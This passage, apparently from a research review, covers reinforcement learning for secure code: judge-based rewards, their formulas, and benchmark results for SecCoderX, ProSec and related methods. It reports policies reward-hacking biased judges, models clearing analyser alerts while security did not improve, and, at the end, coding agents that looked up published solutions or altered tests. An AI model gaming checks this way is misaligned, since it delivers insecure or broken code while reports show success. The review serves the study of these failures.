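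Nobody can observe the three parts separately in ordinary training, so Wang and colleagues planted a known bias. One judge scored answers against a rubric, a written list of requirements. A second judge added half a point whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words or praise for itself. The experiments covered instruction following and health questions, not code or security. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight settings. On a health benchmark, the policy scored 42.8 before training. It scored 47.4 after training with the ordinary judge and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

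The policy found some biases within 70 training steps and others only after more than 450. It tended to find a bias sooner if the rewarded feature was about as common in good answers as in bad ones, and later if the feature appeared mostly in bad answers. If the same holds for code, a policy trained with a security judge would probably learn early to raise its score by adding input checks, sanitizing functions and comments about validation, whether or not they do anything, because these features often accompany secure code.

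How much damage this causes depends partly on the judge's accuracy. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same policy with a weaker and a stronger judge, again on medical and science questions. They compared both judges with a panel of three other models that took no part in training. Before training, the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria. The stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both subjects.

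At regular intervals, the researchers measured what share of the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit were rejected by all three panel members. With the weaker judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. The policy trained with the weaker medical judge peaked on a separate health benchmark at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the scores the judge gave it kept improving.

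The SecCoderX judge gave the right verdict on about 61% of individual programs, averaged over four test collections. GPT-4o-mini agreed with its panel considerably more often than that and was still exploited, although the tasks are too different to compare directly.

### What a verdict is worth

Wu and colleagues used the SecCoderX judge to train three coding models. To create tasks that provoke known weaknesses, they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro vulnerable snippets from PrimeVul and R2Vul. Gemini suggested five or ten software projects in which each snippet's logic might occur, then wrote programming tasks for those projects. This produced about 24,000 tasks covering 24 CWEs and five languages.

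A program earned 2 points if the judge found it free of the task's CWE, and otherwise nothing. The average reward for any group of programs is therefore twice the share that the judge accepts. On PrimeVul, the judge wrongly flagged about 80% of the secure programs and missed about 19% of the vulnerable ones:

secure code: 2 × (1 − 0.798) = 0.40

vulnerable code: 2 × (1 − 0.807) = 0.39

The next table repeats the calculation for all four collections, with half the programs in each treated as vulnerable. The actual share is half or close to it in every collection.

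| Collection | Average reward for secure code | Average reward for vulnerable code | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PrimeVul | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| ProSec | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| SVEN | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| R2Vul | 1.47 | 0.58 | 0.89 |

At the PrimeVul rates, secure code receives almost no more reward than vulnerable code. The judge accepted 88 of the 435 secure programs and 84 of the 435 vulnerable ones. Distinguishing this difference from chance, with the usual margin of two standard errors, would require verdicts on about 15,000 programs of each kind. At the R2Vul rates, it would require about eight of each. The R2Vul rates overstate the judge's accuracy, however, because the judge was trained on R2Vul's training programs.

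A policy writes its own code, so none of these rates applies to it exactly. The ProSec collection may come closest because a language model wrote its programs. In that collection, secure code receives almost three times as much reward as vulnerable code, which is a usable signal. But all four rows describe fixed sets of programs, and the mix a policy writes changes during training. If the judge passes some kinds of vulnerable programs more often than others, training shifts the policy towards those kinds, and the average reward for vulnerable code rises.

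### Why empty code does not win

A policy rewarded only for the judge's approval could earn the full 2 points every time by writing nothing. Wu and colleagues had no functional tests for their tasks, and considered other judges too expensive or too unreliable to score function. They compared each new program with the one that the same model had written for the task before training:

total = format + vulnerability + length + vulnerability × length × (1 + similarity)

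- Format is 1 if the program is in a marked code block, and otherwise 0.
- Vulnerability is the judge's 2 or 0.
- Length is 1 if the new program has between 30% fewer and 50% more lines than the old one, −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 if it falls outside those limits.
- Similarity runs from 0 to 1. It is the share of the old program's syntax tree, a diagram of the code's grammatical structure, that also occurs in the new one. Names do not count.

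The final product links security to function. These are the totals for correctly formatted programs:

| Program | Judge's verdict | Total reward |
|---|---|---:|
| Similar length | Secure | 6 to 8 |
| Similar length | Vulnerable | 2 |
| 40% shorter | Secure | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 60% longer | Vulnerable | −1 |
| Empty | Secure | −3 |
| 60% longer | Secure | −7 to −3 |

The reward suits repairs like the one in the user lookup. Replacing the joined string with a parameterised query changes one line and keeps most of the structure, so the repaired version gets a reward close to 8 if the judge accepts it.

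Longer repairs can receive low rewards. Suppose the secure version of a six-line function adds four lines to check who is requesting the record. The function is 67% longer, so its length score is −2, and the judge's approval multiplies that penalty. The repair therefore receives a lower reward than a vulnerable program of the same length, and keeping more of the original structure lowers the reward further. Wu and colleagues chose the 50% limit because most security fixes add a moderate amount of code, but even a modest fix to a short function can exceed it.

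Resemblance to the model's original program is also a weak proxy for whether the code works. If the original did not work, a close copy probably won't either, but it will still earn the points for length and similarity. Changing a single character can also break a working program while leaving its length and structure almost intact.

### Did the trained models write safer code?

To measure function and security together, Wu and colleagues report the effective safety rate:

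effective safety rate = (1/N) × Σ (function score × security result)

The function score runs from 0 to 1, the security result is 1 for a secure program and 0 for a vulnerable one, and N is the number of tasks. A secure program that passes half its functional tests therefore counts as half a success, and a vulnerable program counts as zero.

They tested each model on two benchmarks. On CyberSecEval, Meta's analyser judged security and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored functionality. On CWEval, both were tested by running the code. The comparison also includes SafeCoder, a 2024 method that trains a model to imitate repaired code, and ProSec, which trains on pairs of better and worse programs. All figures are percentages, and the last two columns average the two benchmarks.

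| Coding model and training | Secure by analyser | Secure by exploit test | Function | Effective safety rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CodeLlama 7B | 64.5 | 23.5 | 39.4 | 20.0 |
| + SafeCoder | 79.1 | 21.0 | 30.9 | 17.2 |
| + ProSec | 77.0 | 16.0 | 20.7 | 11.6 |
| + SecCoderX | 73.6 | 24.4 | 41.8 | 21.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 62.4 | 32.8 | 52.4 | 28.4 |
| + SafeCoder | 70.2 | 18.6 | 37.7 | 19.5 |
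| + ProSec | 71.7 | 14.6 | 23.5 | 13.1 |
| + SecCoderX | 68.7 | 42.0 | 51.0 | 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 61.5 | 33.6 | 57.3 | 32.5 |
| + SafeCoder | 67.9 | 19.5 | 40.4 | 20.2 |
| + ProSec | 69.3 | 27.4 | 37.2 | 20.5 |
| + SecCoderX | 69.4 | 38.7 | 56.3 | 35.8 |

SecCoderX raised the effective safety rate by about 10% to 12% of its starting value, while the earlier methods lowered it by 14% to 54%. The gain was small, at 2.0 to 3.5 percentage points, and the best model still wrote working, secure code only about a third of the time.

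Most of that gain came from the benchmark scored by an analyser, where the effective safety rate rose by 3.0 to 5.3 points. On CWEval, the rate rose by 3.9 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and 1.4 points for the larger Qwen, and fell by 0.9 points for CodeLlama. CWEval has 119 tasks, so a change of 1.4 points represents fewer than two tasks.

SafeCoder and ProSec show a sharper split. Both improved every model's results with the analyser but worsened its results on exploit tests, so an evaluation that used only the analyser would have reported an improvement. Some of the drop on exploit tests may reflect broken programs instead of new vulnerabilities, because a program that does not run may fail those tests too.

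In a further experiment with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, Wu and colleagues removed the judge's verdict from the reward, and the share of secure programs fell by 6.0 points, almost the whole gain from training. The judge's reward was evidently informative on code written by the model being trained, even though the judge did poorly on PrimeVul.

Removing the length term lowered security by nearly as much, 5.7 points. Wu and colleagues suggest that without this limit the policy had too many kinds of program to explore. Removing the term may also have weakened the security bonus, which is multiplied by the length score. Removing the similarity term lowered function by 5.6 points, which shows that the term protected function as intended. But it also raised security by 2.0 points and the effective safety rate, the paper's main measure, by 0.5, so the complete reward was not quite the best by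 that measure.

### Adding a penalty for alerts

A simpler reward adds a score for function to a score for security. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, trained a 1.3-billion-parameter coding model on programming-contest problems with this formula:

reward = 0.6 × function + 0.4 × security

The security score starts at 1 and falls when Bandit, the Python analyser, raises an alert. The function score rises to 0.2 if the program is valid Python, 0.4 if it runs without crashing, and 0.6 if it prints anything. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests the program passes. Small models almost never pass all the tests, so rewarding only complete success would give them little to learn from.

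The evaluation was a pilot with 20 problems per model. The best version wrote valid Python for 12 of the 20, up from 9 before reinforcement learning, and passed at least one test on one problem. Bandit found no security issues in any program from any model, so the security score was always 1 and could not distinguish between the models. Programs for contest problems read some input and print an answer, which leaves little room for vulnerabilities.

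The results also show a weakness in adding the function and security scores. Three of the four models had a mean reward of 0.40, which is what a program earns for perfect security and no function. That figure is odd, because nine of the 20 programs were valid and should have earned some partial credit. But a program that does not parse can collect the full 0.40, since an analyser raises no alerts on code it cannot read. A program that runs, prints a wrong answer and triggers no alert earns 0.76, while one that passes every test but receives the maximum security penalty earns 0.60. A developer might accept that ranking for a password system, but not for a program that sorts a private list of photos.

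### Training on a fixed set of pairs

SecCoderX and SecureCodeRL train online, with the judge scoring new programs as the policy writes them. In offline preference training, someone collects pairs of better and worse programs beforehand, and the policy learns to make the better program in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. The policy cannot learn to exploit new mistakes in the judge because the judging is finished before training starts, but it can still learn any mistakes in the labels. The labels can also come from slow methods, such as exploit tests or expert review, because the programs the policy writes during training don't need labels.

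In *PROSEC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2025) found that only about 0.7% of tasks in an ordinary training collection led to code with a known weakness. They therefore had a language model combine ordinary tasks with situations in which a particular CWE tends to occur. For example, a task about finding the first non-repeating character in a text became a web application that displays the character and the visitor's text. If the application inserts that text into the page unchanged, an attacker can use it to run code in another visitor's browser.

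The policy wrote several programs for each new task. When Meta's analyser flagged one, the policy received the alert and repaired the program, and the analyser checked the repair. The flagged program and its repair then formed a training pair. Xu and colleagues took both from the policy's own output so that training would change its general style as little as possible.

If a cleaning function appears only in the winning programs of these pairs, the policy may start to call it everywhere, even when a program prints text to a terminal and cleaning would corrupt the output. Xu and colleagues added pairs for the original, harmless task, in which the normal program won and the repaired web program lost. These added pairs train the policy to use the defence only where the task calls for it.

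Xu and colleagues report that ProSec made models 25% to 35% more secure than SafeCoder did, without making them less useful. However, they measured security with CyberSecEval, whose analyser had also labelled the training pairs. Wu and colleagues' results conflict with the claim about usefulness. With ProSec, CodeLlama still solved 26.0% of ordinary HumanEval+ problems on one attempt, but the share it solved within ten attempts fell from 57.3% to 34.8%, probably because its answers had become less varied. For the larger Qwen model, Wu and colleagues reused ProSec pairs made for CodeLlama, so that comparison leaves out one of the method's main features, which is making pairs for the specific model being trained.

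Learning from pairs also did not clearly beat imitating secure code in their tests. SafeCoder, which imitates secure code, had a higher effective safety rate than ProSec, which learns from pairs, on two of the three models. The two methods were almost level on the third.

A secure program and its vulnerable counterpart are often nearly identical, which makes training harder. In the user lookup only the query line matters, yet a standard preference method spreads its adjustments over the whole program. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) found such methods ineffective for secure code. Its alternative, localized preference optimization, uses a mask to focus training on the security-related tokens in both programs and adds a term to protect the quality of the rest. Frontier models supplied the pairs, along with an explanation of each flaw and its repair.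 Hasan and colleagues report substantially less insecure code and better code overall. The method relies on correctly locating the security-related tokens, which is easier for a query built by joining strings than for a missing permission check.

### Clearing alerts without removing weaknesses

An analyser's verdict can diverge from real security even without any training. Lunghi and colleagues gave coding models an analyser's alerts and measured the effect. In the two strategies they designed, Semgrep checks the code after each new line. If it raises an alert, the system deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the alert to the model's instructions or to a comment in the code, and lets the model continue. Two other strategies, versions of an existing method called FDSP, have the model repair a finished program until an analyser finds no problems.

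Three models and four strategies gave 12 comparisons with unguided code on the 73 RiskyPy tasks. The share of programs that worked and triggered no alert rose significantly in all 12, by 12 to 48 percentage points. When the independent GPT-5.1 judge decided which working programs were secure, the improvement was significant in only two comparisons, both with DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the most capable of the three models.

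For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, putting alerts in the instructions raised the share of programs that worked and had no alerts from 17.8% to 39.7%, but the share that worked and were secure according to the judge fell from 31.5% to 28.8%. A reward based on Semgrep and a functional test would have risen sharply.

The judge agreed with each of two engineers on about three-quarters of programs, so its errors could hide some real improvements, and 73 tasks are too few to detect small ones. The ten results without a significant gain therefore do not prove that guidance had no effect, but they do show that the analyser's own count greatly overstated the benefit.

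On BaxBench, the collection of server applications, a Semgrep alert conflicted with the task. Each application runs in a container, an isolated environment, and has to accept connections from outside it, so the specification requires the network address 0.0.0.0. Semgrep has a rule against that address. In 79 of 83 cases, the models removed the required setting, which left users unable to reach the application, although their instructions were to follow a recommendation only if it did not conflict with the task.

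An exploit test can reward a broken program, just as an analyser can, unless the same program must also pass a functional test. Attackers cannot reach aplainly broken program, so their attacks on it fail. With DeepSeek, the share of applications that an attack defeated fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, but the share that worked also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%, and the share that both worked and resisted attack fell from 38.9% to 28.6%.

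On this benchmark, alerts did little to predict whether an attack would succeed. Attacks succeeded against 41.0% of DeepSeek's working applications and 38.6% of the working applications that an analyser had flagged. On another benchmark, SecEvalPlus, the analysers flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but failed a security test. A training penalty for alerts would not have discouraged a policy from writing the other 94% or more.

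### Choosing what to reward

These results favour a reward that requires function and security from the same program. Separate averages can mislead, because if half of a model's programs work and half are secure, the share that are both could be anything from 0% to 50%. Where functional tests and exploit tests exist, a developer can reward only programs that pass both. Without those tests, SecCoderX's multiplication approximates this approach, though its limit on length needs care.

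Developers should also keep the training judge out of the evaluation, because a policy that has learned the judge's errors will score well where the judge is wrong. It also helps to run an outside check during training, as Mahmoud and colleagues did with their panel. If the training score rises while the outside score stays flat, developers can stop before the policy gets worse.

Even an accurate judge rewards only the qualities it is set up to assess. Evaluators who followed the rubric preferred the policy trained with Mahmoud and colleagues' stronger judge, but evaluators without the rubric preferred the original model. The trained policy's answers covered more points but were less accurate and less concise. SecCoderX's judge checks each program for a single CWE, so its reward likewise does not penalize other weaknesses.

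A developer therefore has to decide whose standard the reward should represent. *The Verification Horizon*, by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models (Qwen Team, 2026), gives a detailed account of such choices. It describes rewards based on tests, rubrics, user feedback and an automated agent that inspects finished software. For web interfaces, the rubric lists functional correctness, visual quality, layout and ease of use, but not security.

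The Qwen Team calls users the most faithful source of reward because they know what they wanted, and reports that training on their feedback improved results on five internal benchmarks. That argument is weaker for security because developers saw no difference in almost three-quarters of the CodePrefBench security pairs, even when asked to look for one. A reward based on their votes would usually be the same for the secure and vulnerable versions.

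Expert verdicts come closer to the right standard, but experts cannot supply the reward directly because training generates too many programs for them to review. SecCoderX's training used up to 24,000 tasks, with ten programs per task in each of five passes, or about 1.2 million programs. If each program took nine minutes to review, as long as developers spent on each CodePrefBench security pair, the work would take 180,000 hours. Experts can label a much smaller set to train a judge, but the policy can then exploit the judge's mistakes.

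Exploit tests are harder to fool with a reassuring comment or function name, but the policy may learn to stop only the attacks in the tests. It may also find ways around the tests. The Qwen Team found that some coding agents looked up the published solution or altered the tests. After the team filtered out poor tasks and began monitoring how agents reached their answers, the share of tasks agents solved by such shortcuts fell from 28.6% to 0.6% across three benchmarks, and the share they solved legitimately rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. Those were functional tests, but a policy with access to its exploit tests could take similar shortcuts.
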